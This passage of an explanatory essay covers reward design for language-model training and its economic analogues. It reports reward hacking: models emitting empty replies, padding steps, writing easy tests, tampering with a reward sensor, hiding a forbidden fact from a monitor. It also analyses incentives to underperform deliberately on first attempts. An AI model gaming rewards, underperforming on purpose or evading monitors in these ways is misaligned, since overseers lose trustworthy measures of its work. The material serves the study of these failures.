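| 3 (mistake) | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Summing the scores gives even the mistake positive credit, because a good step follows it. Taking the minimum also penalizes the first two steps for leading to the mistake, and adding more steps cannot raise the credit. In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by giving most of the weight to the lowest scores.

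They trained three models on about 8,000 problems. With the sum, training of the 7-billion-parameter math model collapsed at step 25, whether or not the training also rewarded right answers. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The model had learned to describe what a solution would involve without doing the calculations. In one example, it listed seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never put in the numbers.

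With the minimum, the same model averaged 49.3% when trained on step scores alone, compared with 48.3% when rewarded only for right answers. On one of the tests, training on step scores matched the accuracy of right-answer rewards in only about 30% as many training steps. Combining step scores on every problem with known answers for only a tenth of them did best, at 53.3%.

Most of that last gain comes from a single test, AMC23, where the combined method scored 82.5% and each of the others 60.0%. On the other four tests, the averages were about 46.0% for the combination, 45.4% for step scores and 45.3% for right answers. But the combination also had the highest average for both of the other models, two to three points above the better single reward, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than this model's five-test average suggests.

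Using the minimum delayed the exploitation of step scores but did not end it. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model without known answers, the step rewards rose sharply around training step 270 while the number of correct answers fell. The model had started to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right and cannot detect that a reply has ended, so it marks no error in such replies. The same problem appeared in all their experiments of this kind.

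The program split solutions into steps at blank lines, and one version of the training penalised solutions with more steps. Another exploit was to leave out the blank lines, which the model learned to do so that its entire solution counted as one step.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw an even faster collapse. They trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, and rewarded it only with the lowest step score from a process reward model. Within 100 training steps, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy had fallen to 0%. The model's entire response to every problem was the same sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which scored highly because it contained no mistake.

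Even a partial reward for right answers did not always prevent collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores in their combined method, the model broke down at training step 365. A few long, highly repetitive responses had ended in the right answer and received full reward, and within five updates the model was repeating itself everywhere. This is better described as a failure of both rewards than of the minimum alone, since neither the answer checker nor the step scorer penalized the repetition.

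### Paying for progress

A step can be correct without bringing the solution any closer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. At the time, process reward models trained on automatic labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2% over models that scored outcomes.

The measure uses a second model, the *prover*, which tries to finish the problem from the solution so far. If a step raises the prover's success rate from 30% to 50%, the step scores 0.2. Restating the question normally scores about 0, because it doesn't improve the prover's success rate.

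Using the model itself as the prover would add nothing, because ordinary training on right answers already estimates how much each step changes the model's chance of success. A very strong prover is unhelpful too, because it succeeds after almost any step. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of success after a good step and 0.1 after a poor one, and the prover is the same model with several attempts. With four attempts, the prover's chances are 0.76 and 0.34, so the difference grows from 0.2 to about 0.42. With 32 attempts, the chances are almost 1 and 0.97, and the difference nearly disappears.

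In reinforcement learning on MATH, Setlur and colleagues added this progress score to an outcome reward for models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with the outcome reward alone, and training matched the outcome-only result with about a sixth as much data. The smaller model was the better prover for both models, although both soon surpassed it during training.

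Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success itself instead of the change in it. The trained model then began every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". If the prover has a 70% chance of success before and after that step, rewarding the chance itself gives 0.7 for a step that accomplished nothing, while rewarding the change gives 0. They saw similar failures in several training runs.

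Over a finished solution, the changes add up to the prover's chance of success at the end minus its chance at the start. The final chance is 1 or 0, because the answer is either right or wrong, and the starting chance depends only on the problem, which the model did not write. The total therefore ranks solutions exactly as an outcome reward does, in line with the shaping theorem. In Setlur and colleagues' method, however, each step gets credit only for its own change. This gives the model new information about individual steps, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, because a step might help the prover without helping the model.

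For the cancellation to help, the final value must also be accurate. Tiwari and colleagues trained the same small model with a different scorer, which estimates the chance of success after each step, and rewarded only the last estimate. Adding up the changes between estimates would give the same reward, apart from a fixed starting value, because the intermediate estimates cancel. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 during training, but accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%.

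To find out what the scorer was rewarding, they reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. The rest may not reflect better reasoning either, since accuracy did not rise with the score. Such a small model would solve few AIME problems under any reward, so the experiment is better evidence that scores can rise without accuracy than that this reward destroys an existing ability.

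### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Developers can instead reward only the final answer, which gives a model no credit for padding or for a wrong answer that reads well. But they need to know the correct answer (some substitute the model's own majority answer), and a model can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning.

A model that cannot derive an answer may still be able to guess candidates and test them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that outcome rewards encourage this on difficult scientific questions, because guessing and checking sometimes earns the full reward and giving up never does. A correct answer also earns the same reward whether the model derived it or found it by guessing. The paper proposes a controlled training experiment to test the conjecture, and suggests penalising the method as well as the result.

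Uesato and colleagues measured the problem directly by asking annotators to look for mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer. After reinforcement learning on final answers, starting from a model that had seen only a few worked examples, 12.4% of such solutions contained a reasoning error. With their process-based reinforcement learning, 3.8% did. However, the annotators disagreed a good deal. The two figures fall to 2.1% and 0.5% if both annotators had to find an error, and rise to 22.8% and 7.1% if only one did.

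Besides receiving a different reward, the process-based model had first learned from human-written solutions. When Uesato and colleagues gave the outcome-trained model the same start and let a reward model choose among its answers, its error rate was 3.7%. The reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its scores agreed more closely with the annotators' labels for individual steps. So on these simple problems, good reasoning required more than checking final answers, but not rewards based on human step labels.

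Lightman and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, though only for choosing among solutions. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from a large process reward model than from checking the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute this difference to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

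Gao, Cheng and Setlur, each working with colleagues, got their best reinforcement learning results by combining step scores with a reward for the final answer. More recent work tries to stop the step scores from overriding the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) considers step scores problematic as the main reward because a trained scorer has systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that combining the rewards can give a fluent but wrong solution a large bonus for its steps.

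Its remedy takes several solutions to the same problem, averages the step bonuses of the wrong ones, and subtracts that average from each wrong solution's bonus. Wrong solutions with bonuses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would then receive 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The model still learns which wrong solutions had better steps, but wrong solutions as a group gain nothing from sounding plausible.

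## Rewarding improvement on one's own first attempt

Setlur and colleagues measured a model's progress from a starting value the model could not influence. Other training methods measure progress from the model's first answer, so a worse first answer leaves more room for improvement.

In the bill example, the forecaster believes on Monday that the bill has a 0.5 chance of passing, and its honest report on Friday will earn 0.91 on average. If the evaluator pays S(Friday) − S(Monday), a Monday report of r brings an average payment of

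0.91 − [0.75 − (r − 0.5)²] = 0.16 + (r − 0.5)².

The honest report gets 0.91 − 0.75 = 0.16, the lowest value this formula can take. Every false report gets more, and a report of 0 or 1 gets the most, 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41. Because the formula subtracts Monday's score, it rewards the false reports that the score would normally penalize.

A forecaster who believes on Monday that the bill has a 0.8 chance of passing would earn the most by reporting 0. That report would add 0.64 to the payment, while a report of 1 would add only 0.04. The forecaster would therefore tell the evaluator that the bill is certain to fail, despite expecting it to pass.

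An evaluator who wants to encourage improvement can avoid this by also paying for the accuracy of both reports. If S₁ and S₂ are the two scores and the improvement has weight α, the total is

S₁ + S₂ + α(S₂ − S₁) = (1 − α)S₁ + (1 + α)S₂.

The forecaster does best by reporting honestly on Monday as long as α is below 1. At exactly 1, Monday's report doesn't affect the total, and above 1 the forecaster again gains by misreporting.

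### A bonus for fixing mistakes

SCoRe, a training method from Google DeepMind, uses this formula with α = 10. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduced the method, which aims to teach a language model to correct its own mistakes without outside help. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction saying that the answer might contain an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to judge for itself whether its answer needs correcting.

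Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of the competition-style problems in the MATH dataset on its first attempt but only 41.4% on its second. On the second attempt, it changed wrong answers to right ones on 4.6% of the problems and right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

In SCoRe's second stage of training, each attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second attempt also earns 10 times the change. Leaving aside a small penalty for drifting away from the original model, the two attempts together earn −9r₁ + 11r₂:

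| First attempt | Second attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |

A model that can solve a problem immediately would earn 2 by doing so, and 11 by first giving a wrong answer on purpose.

Genuine mistakes earn less reward than deliberate ones, because the model often fails to fix them. Suppose it fixes a fraction ρ of its wrong first answers and spoils a fraction δ of its right ones. On average, a right first answer then earns −9 + 11(1 − ρ − δ) more reward than a wrong one. This difference is positive only if ρ + δ is below about 0.18.

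After training, the model fixed 14.5% of its wrong first answers on MATH and spoiled about 2.3% of its right ones. At those rates, a right first answer was worth about 0.15 more in total reward than a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues tested a Gemini 1.0 Pro model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. There the rates were about 32% and 6%, and a right first answer was worth about 2.1 less than a wrong one. So the better a model gets at fixing mistakes, the more the total reward favours making them. Deliberate mistakes would probably earn even more, since they should be easier for the model to fix.

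### Which attempt gets the credit

The total reward influences the first attempt only if training credits the first attempt with what happens later. With a discount factor of γ, the first attempt's credit is

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂.

Kumar and colleagues used γ = 0 in their main experiments, so the first attempt got credit for its own correctness and nothing else. They do not describe this as a safeguard against weak first attempts, but it does remove the direct incentive for them. The table gives the first attempt's credit when the second attempt is right:

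| Discount factor γ | Bonus weight α | Credit if the first attempt is right | Credit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 |

The bonus applies only to the second attempt, when the model can no longer change its first answer. If the first answer was right, the second attempt receives 1 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. If the first answer was wrong, the second attempt receives 11 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right second answer receives 11 points more than a wrong one in both cases, so the bonus never favors a wrong second answer.

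Kumar and colleagues also tried a discount factor of γ = 0.8 with a bonus weight of α = 1. The model stopped revising its answers, just as it did in standard training over two attempts. But this run is poor evidence on whether the bonus encourages weak first attempts, because a right first answer still earned 0.2 more credit than a wrong one. With α = 10, a right first answer would earn less credit than a wrong one whenever γ exceeds 0.1, so a proper test would combine α = 10 with a γ well above 0.1.

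The main results, as percentages of problems solved, were:

| Model | MATH, first attempt | MATH, second attempt | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| After SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 64.6 |

The small fall in first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval amounts to two problems out of 164, which could easily be chance. On MATH, first-attempt accuracy improved a good deal. Kumar and colleagues also trained a model without the bonus, which solved 60.0% of the MATH problems on its first attempt and 62.6% on its second. The model trained with the bonus did 1.8 points better on the second attempt and no worse on the first. That gain is only nine problems out of 500, but the comparison is direct, and the result fits the prediction that a bonus doesn't harm first attempts when they receive none of the credit.

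An improvement bonus could still do harm by affecting which version of a model is kept. Kumar and colleagues kept the version of each model that had the highest reward during training. If that reward included the bonus, this would have favoured versions with weak first attempts, even though training itself did not. There is no clear sign of this in the first-attempt scores.

### Models that stop revising

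Kumar and colleagues were trying to solve almost the opposite problem from a deliberately weak first attempt. When they used standard reinforcement learning to reward only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon learned to leave its answer unchanged most of the time.

The proposed explanation is that two strategies can do equally well on the training problems. A model can learn to find and fix its errors, or it can learn to give the best possible first answer and then repeat it. Only the first strategy helps on new problems that the model initially gets wrong. Training models to imitate examples of successful corrections did not solve the problem either, as these models tended to make only small edits or none.

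SCoRe therefore has an earlier stage, which rewards the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's output. This makes the two attempts differ before the second stage rewards both and adds the bonus. Leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy on MATH to 59.2% on the first attempt and 61.4% on the second. A model trained to answer only once had the highest first-attempt accuracy, at 61.8%, but fell to 59.4% when asked to try again.

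Other researchers have had less success with the method. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) describes training of this kind collapsing in small models, and suggests that they had too little ability to correct themselves in the first place. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, wrote their own version of SCoRe and applied it to two small open models. It did no better than plain training on two attempts:

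| Model and answer | No training | Two attempts, no bonus | SCoRe | PAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, first | 53.2 | 62.1 | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, final | 52.4 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama3-8B, first | 28.7 | 33.3 | 32.0 | 35.1 |
| Llama3-8B, final | 26.6 | 35.4 | 35.2 | 36.7 |

In PAG, the model checks its answer and writes a new one only if it judges the first wrong. Jiang and colleagues kept a bonus for improvement and, like Kumar and colleagues, gave each turn credit only for its own rewards. They found this crucial for stable training. Llama's first attempts scored 1.3 points lower with SCoRe than with plain two-attempt training, but the bonus is unlikely to have caused the drop, because PAG also rewards improvement and produced the best first attempts.

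### Have models learned to start badly?

A discount factor of zero protects the first attempt only if training treats the two attempts as separate steps. Many methods for language models treat the whole exchange as one piece of text and give every word in it the same credit. *MTDrive* (2026), which trains a driving system to revise its plans over several turns, points out that this rewards a poor first plan when the second is good. It instead scores each turn separately and credits that score only to the words of that turn.

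Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this problem in *Confident First, Reflective Second*. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The model looks at a selection of frames and commits to an answer. It can then fetch more frames and revise. In the relevant comparison, the reward was 1 for a correct final answer plus a bonus c for correcting a wrong one, and every part of the text got the same credit. The model therefore earned more for making a mistake and fixing it (1 + c) than for being right from the start (1).

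Accuracy before and after this training, in per cent, was as follows:

| Test | First answer, before | First answer, after | Final answer, before | Final answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 60.4 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 |
| MLVU | 65.9 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| LongVideoBench | 58.3 | 57.9 | 57.6 | 61.2 |

The first answers stopped improving, but they did not get clearly worse. Lin and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require the model to fail deliberately. If a model fixes a fraction ρ of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction δ of its right ones, a right first answer raises the chance of a right final answer by only 1 − ρ − δ. So as the model gets better at revising, it has less reason to get the first answer right, even when the reward depends only on the final answer. If the model is rewarded only for improvement, a right first answer lowers its expected reward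 by ρ + δ.

The bonus may also have been too weak to encourage wrong first answers. On questions where the model fetched new frames, it corrected only about a quarter of its wrong first answers, so answering wrongly at first still lowered its expected reward unless c was large.

When Lin and colleagues changed the training so that the first answer got credit only for its own correctness, first-answer accuracy on Video-MME rose from 60.3% to 61.0%, and final accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.6%. These gains are consistent with the shared credit having made first answers worse, but they are small, and the team trained each version only once.

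The complete method also raises the weight on first answers whenever their accuracy falls too far below a fixed reference, and it protects them from side effects of learning to revise, which can occur because the same network writes both answers. This version reached 64.2% on first answers and 64.5% on final ones, a gain of 0.3 points, compared with 0.5 under the shared reward. A developer who ranked the two models by improvement would therefore have chosen the worse one.

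First answers do not always stall under reinforcement learning. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared two mathematical reasoning models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 points in the larger model and 7.7 in the smaller one, while later reflection added only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

Some trained agents start badly and improve later, which can look like the distortion. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents trained over many turns had little advantage over the untrained model early in a task, and even did worse. They did better later, especially after errors. The study does not trace this pattern to a reward for improvement. Agents that have practised long tasks may have learned more about recovering from errors than about avoiding them.

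None of these training runs from 2025 and 2026 shows a model learning to fail its first attempt to earn a reward for fixing it. This is limited evidence of safety, because few of the runs both gave a large bonus for improvement and let that bonus reinforce the first attempt. Developers who reward improvement often apply the reward to other parts of the model's output. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), for instance, a model earns a reward only if it fails, writes a reflection on what went wrong and then succeeds. Applied to the whole path, this criterion would reward failing first and give nothing for succeeding at once. But training applies the reward only to the words of the reflection, so it does not reinforce the failed attempt.

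A model can also learn to correct itself without being rewarded for improvement. One version of the method in *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores every attempt as right or wrong and every self-check as accurate or not, then compares each action's score with those of other actions that followed the same record of successes and failures. A right answer after one failure therefore earns extra credit if most attempts in that position fail, and the earlier failure earns nothing.

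Rewards for improvement can be useful enough that developers will want to keep them. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) describes a search system in which the reward for each turn is the increase in F1, a measure of how much the current answer overlaps with the correct one. Replacing these rewards with a single reward for the final answer lowered performance by about 4% on simple questions and about 15% on questions that require combining several facts.

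### Inflating the final score

A model can also appear to improve because the evaluator overrates its later work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one language model as both author and judge of college application essays. As author, the model revised each of 23 human-written essays five times, using the comments and scores it gave as judge. Three human annotators rated each version without seeing the other versions of the same essay.

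With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revised essays much higher than the humans did, and the human ratings fell in the last round. A second copy of the judge, which saw only one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ratings. The gap between the first judge's scores and the human ratings was smaller with GPT-4.

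People had written the starting essays, so those were not the problem, and the model had not been trained, so it had not learned to exploit the judge through rewards. Pan and colleagues found that the inflation depended on what the author and the judge could both see. When the two had access to different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was no longer statistically significant. An evaluator who rewards improvement should therefore have a judge score each version separately, without knowing which came first.

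### What short horizons prevent, and what they cost

Using a zero discount factor to protect the first attempt is a case of *myopic optimisation*, which credits each action only with its immediate reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimisation as a remedy for multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one step to make a later step's reward easier to get.

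An agent trained this way might never learn to prepare for anything. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add *non-myopic approval*, in which an overseer judges how useful an action is likely to be later, before seeing the outcome, and includes that judgement in the immediate reward. The agent can then learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

They prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, whereas an agent trained with this method has no incentive to influence any of them. The agent trained with this method can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action. The theorem concerns only the incentives that training creates, so an agent could still pursue a long-term scheme for some other reason.

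Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three artificial settings. In the one most like an improvement reward, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was rewarded when it passed those tests. The model could set its own standard, much as the low-start forecaster does. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote tests that were correct but too easy. It earned a higher measured reward than the myopically trained model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both models received the same rewards at each step, and the training differed only in how it credited those rewards to the models' actions.

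The other two settings gave similar results. In one, a language model had to make decisions without using a certain fact about each applicant, but under ordinary training it learned to pass that fact to itself in a form that a monitor missed. In the other, an agent in a simple grid world learned to interfere with the sensor that determined its reward. Myopic training prevented both behaviours. Farquhar and colleagues designed these settings to make such behaviour possible, so the results provide little evidence of how often it occurs elsewhere. In the programming task, they also had to tell the model that it was a "bad programmer" so that training had room to improve it, and they think this affected what it learned.

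The protection disappeared when approval depended on real results. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task after each action and used the outcome as the approval score. The agent learned to pass the forbidden information to the frozen model. Setlur and colleagues' prover also scores a step by trying to finish the problem. This is less worrying in mathematics, where the final answer is easy to check, but it would be risky wherever bad behaviour can still earn a good outcome score.

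Short horizons have a drawback, because a poor first attempt is sometimes worth making if it leads to a better one. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors over several rounds of testing and revision. A program scored 0 if its results were wrong, and 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard version if they were correct. When the researchers credited each round only with its own score, training failed to reward early programs that were poor but led to fast ones later.

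Suppose a cautious model writes a correct program that runs at the standard speed and leaves it unchanged for three rounds, scoring 1.3 each time. An ambitious model tries a harder design that fails in the first round and then runs at four times the standard speed, scoring 0, 4.3 and 4.3. With γ = 0, the first round gets credit of 1.3 for the cautious program and 0 for the ambitious one. With γ = 0.4, the credits are about 2.0 and 2.4, so training favours the ambitious design.

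Baronio and colleagues chose γ = 0.4 after comparing several ways of adding up the scores. The resulting model did worse in the first round than some alternatives but improved most over eight rounds. On 100 new tasks, the final model and one trained on single attempts both found a correct program for 82%, but the final model's best programs averaged 1.10 times the standard speed, compared with 0.85 for the other model's.

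This weaker first round differs from the distortion that an improvement bonus would produce. Kevin's first program always earned credit for its own score, so making it worse could increase the reward only if that led to better programs later. Under SCoRe's total reward, a worse first answer increases the reward even if it contributes nothing to the second.

Non-myopic approval might recover some of what a short horizon loses. An expert could approve of an ambitious program that doesn't work yet because its design is promising, but only if the expert recognises the promise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Their method would have had difficulty teaching it. In the grid world, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do well when approval was less accurate, and agents with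 longer horizons were more likely to tamper with the sensor. Farquhar and colleagues considered the method probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

### Athletes and schools

People face the same incentive when they supply the baseline for their own later evaluation. In many contact sports, athletes take a test of memory, attention and reaction speed before the season and again after a blow to the head. Medical staff compare the two results to help decide whether the athlete can play.

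Suppose an athlete scores 80 when healthy and 65 with a concussion, and the staff investigate any drop of more than 10 points. If the athlete tried their best on the preseason baseline test, the concussion produces a drop of 15 points and the staff investigate. If the athlete deliberately scored 70 on that test, the drop is only 5 points and the injury may go unnoticed. The athlete gains playing time but risks a second injury before the first has healed.

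It is hard to know how many athletes do this. Test designers include checks for implausibly low scores, but tiredness, a noisy room or a misunderstood instruction can also cause them, and an athlete who holds back only slightly may pass the checks. The number of suspicious baselines is therefore an unreliable estimate of how many athletes underperformed deliberately. Researchers can ask volunteers to underperform and count how many the checks catch, but this measures how easy the deception is to detect, not how common it is.

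From 2016, the government judged primary schools in England partly on the progress their pupils made between seven and eleven. The results at eleven came mostly from national tests marked outside the school, but the baseline at seven came from teachers' assessments. A school that taught children throughout those years could therefore improve its later progress score by marking its seven-year-olds harshly.

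Some children attend a separate infant school until seven and then move to a junior school. The assessments at seven were the infant school's final results, so it had a reason to mark generously. The junior school then had to show progress from a baseline it had not set. If infant schools gave higher marks to similar pupils than schools that kept pupils until eleven, this would suggest that incentives affected the marking, but it would not show whether the infant schools were too generous, the other schools were too harsh, or both.

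The government has since moved the baseline to the first weeks of school, when children are four or five. Teachers still carry out the assessment, but schools do not receive the numerical scores. A low score would also not benefit the school for about seven years, and the head teacher may well have left by then. This delay is rather like a low discount factor, since the person who sets the baseline may get little credit for the improvement.

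## Targets that rise with past results

In many jobs, every result helps set the next target, whereas a school that marks its seven-year-olds harshly lowers only one baseline for each group of children. A salesperson who sells 120 cars against a target of 100 may face a target of 120 the next year. Economists call it the *ratchet effect* when people hold back their performance because good results today raise tomorrow's target.

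Suppose a company pays a worker b for each unit of output above a target and deducts b for each unit below it. The worker produces y₁ in the first year and y₂ in the second. The first target is T₁, and the second rises by μ for each unit by which the worker beat the first:

T₂ = T₁ + μ(y₁ − T₁).

If the worker gives next year's pay a weight of δ, the two years together are worth

b(y₁ − T₁) + δb(y₂ − T₂).

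One more unit in the first year adds b to that year's pay. It also raises the second target by μ, which lowers the value of the second year's pay by δμb. The extra unit is therefore worth b(1 − δμ). If the company adds the whole excess to the next target (μ = 1) and δ is 0.9, only a tenth of the incentive is left.

Suppose b is 10 and producing y units requires effort of y²/2. The worker stops when the effort of one more unit, about y, equals what that unit is worth. With a fixed target, the worker produces 10 units each year. With the rising target, the worker produces 1 unit in the first year and 10 in the second, because no later target depends on the second year's output.

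Raising the target more slowly preserves less of the incentive the longer the scheme runs. With μ = 0.5, 55% of the incentive remains over two years. If the scheme continues indefinitely, half of today's extra unit is added to next year's target, a quarter to the target after that, and so on. The extra unit is then worth b(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δμ), which is only 18% of b.

With μ = 1 and no discounting, the payments telescope, just as shaping rewards do, so the worker's total pay depends only on the last result and the first target. This is harmless for an agent travelling to a goal, because only its arrival matters. But a company wants output every year, and telescoping removes the reward for producing anything before the last year.

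### Why able firms imitate less able ones

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes the use of current results to set future targets as almost universal in economic planning. It models a firm that faces an explicit target-setting rule over many periods, under uncertainty. As in the two-year example, the firm must weigh higher rewards now against harder targets later.

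*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) points out that Weitzman's planner commits to a scheme in advance, which real planners seldom do. In the paper's model, the planner offers a firm new terms in each of two periods and can set the second period's terms using anything it learned in the first. The firm has either high or low ability, and the planner sees only its output. Because payments to the firm have a social cost, the planner wants to leave it as little profit as possible.

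Suppose producing y units costs a less able firm y²/2 and an able one y²/4. The planner pays 10 per unit and charges a fixed fee of 50. The less able firm does best by producing 10 units, which leaves it with no profit. The able firm does best in that year by producing 20, for a profit of 200 − 50 − 100 = 50. But this output reveals its ability, and next year the planner can raise the fee to 100 and take the whole profit. If the planner instead mistakes it for a less able firm, the terms stay the same:

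| Able firm's first-year output | First-year profit | Second-year profit | Total at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 units | 25 | 50 | 70 |

The planner in the model knows that a low output may come from an able firm, so it may offer a lower bonus in the second year, which leaves an able firm less profit. With these costs, an able firm still earns more by imitating a less able one as long as the second-year bonus is above about 7.5. Freixas and colleagues show that, depending on the terms, the able firm may always imitate the less able one, never imitate it, or choose at random whether to do so.

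The planner can make it more costly for an able firm to imitate a less able one by raising the first-year bonus. In the example, an able firm would reveal itself if that bonus were at least 13.4. Freixas and colleagues find that when a higher bonus always makes imitation more costly, the best first-year bonus is at least as high as it would be in a one-year relationship. The planner's best choice may even be to offer terms that lead the less able firm to stop producing, because an able firm would then have to stop producing to imitate it.

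A binding promise to keep the same terms for both years would solve the problem in the example. The able firm would produce 20 units each year and keep its profit of 50. More generally, a planner who can commit never does worse, because it can promise the scheme it would have used anyway. But a promise may not be credible if a new planner can break it, and long-term schemes are hard to design, especially when new information keeps arriving. Commitment also helps only if the promised rule is good, since a promise to raise every target by the full excess would preserve the ratchet effect.

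Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, reached an even more pessimistic conclusion about agents whose effort and ability are both hidden. Whatever scheme the evaluator offers in the first period, some agents of different ability will produce the same result.

### Factories, offices and laboratories

Soviet planners raised a factory's later targets when it met or exceeded its plan, according to Berliner (1954) and Bergson (1976), both cited in Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*. The older Soviet bonus scheme paid managers for each unit of output above the target and deducted a larger amount for each unit below it. A newer scheme let the firm choose its own target within limits and paid more for ambitious targets. Freixas and colleagues found that under either scheme, firms could gain by hiding their ability.

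Piece-rate workers face a similar problem when an employer responds to high earnings by cutting the pay per piece. The sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in an American machine shop in the 1940s, described colleagues who limited their earnings on easy jobs because they expected such a cut. Workers may also restrict output to protect slower colleagues or to make the work last, so low output alone is not enough to identify the motive.

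Laboratory experiments can separate these motives better. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed substantial ratchet effects without competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. This may be because an able worker whose employer raises the requirements can take a better offer elsewhere.

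In modern companies, targets still follow past results. SF Magazine's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes research by Bol and Lill, who found that bank boards used past profits when setting a manager's next profit target. Aranda, Arellano and Dávila studied target setting for five years in a travel company with hundreds of branches. Dávila's business school, IESE (2015), reports that targets worked best when they were also based on the results of people in similar roles. A branch manager can't lower that part of the target by holding back, unless the managers collude.

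But a rising target does not always discourage effort. Suppose each extra sale today brings ρ extra sales next year, because some customers return. An extra sale is then worth

b[1 + δ(ρ − μ)].

If ρ is 0.8 and μ is 0.5, an extra sale this year raises next year's sales by 0.8 and next year's target by only 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the extra sale is worth b + 0.9(0.8 − 0.5)b = 1.27b to the manager, who therefore has more reason to work hard than if it affected only this year's bonus.

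Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, argue that earlier tests could find a ratchet effect where none existed. They tested whether good results make the next target seem harder to managers. In nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, targets instead seemed easier after good results, particularly where the company's commitments were credible, so the researchers rejected the ratchet hypothesis for these managers. Success may also have made the managers more confident, which would make any target seem easier. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that people are holding back whenever targets rise.

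### Saving good news for bad years

Some evaluators value an unbroken record, such as profits that rise every year. Suppose a firm's true profits over four years are 10, 14, 11 and 15. Honest reports would show a fall in the third year. If the managers set aside 2 in the second year and release it in the third, they can report 10, 12, 13 and 15, which adds up to the same total but rises every year.

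The managers lose little by hiding part of a good year's result, because a rise of 2 continues the run of increases just as well as a rise of 4. Adding the hidden 2 to the third year's result turns a fall into a rise. Reporting the full 14 would also have raised the standard for the third year, so the ratchet effect gives them a second reason to hide part of the result.

This works only while good years provide enough to cover the bad ones. If true profits drop to 12 in the fifth year, the managers need to report at least 16, so they have to borrow 4 from the sixth. They must then report at least 17 in the sixth year and also make up the 4, which takes a true profit of 21.

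Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, examined companies' quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1996 for signs that managers push results over thresholds. This would leave unusually few results just below a threshold and unusually many just above it. They found this pattern at zero profit, at the profit from the same quarter a year earlier, and at analysts' forecasts. Firms that seemed to have boosted their earnings just over a threshold later did worse than similar firms, as one would expect if they had raised current earnings at the expense of later earnings.

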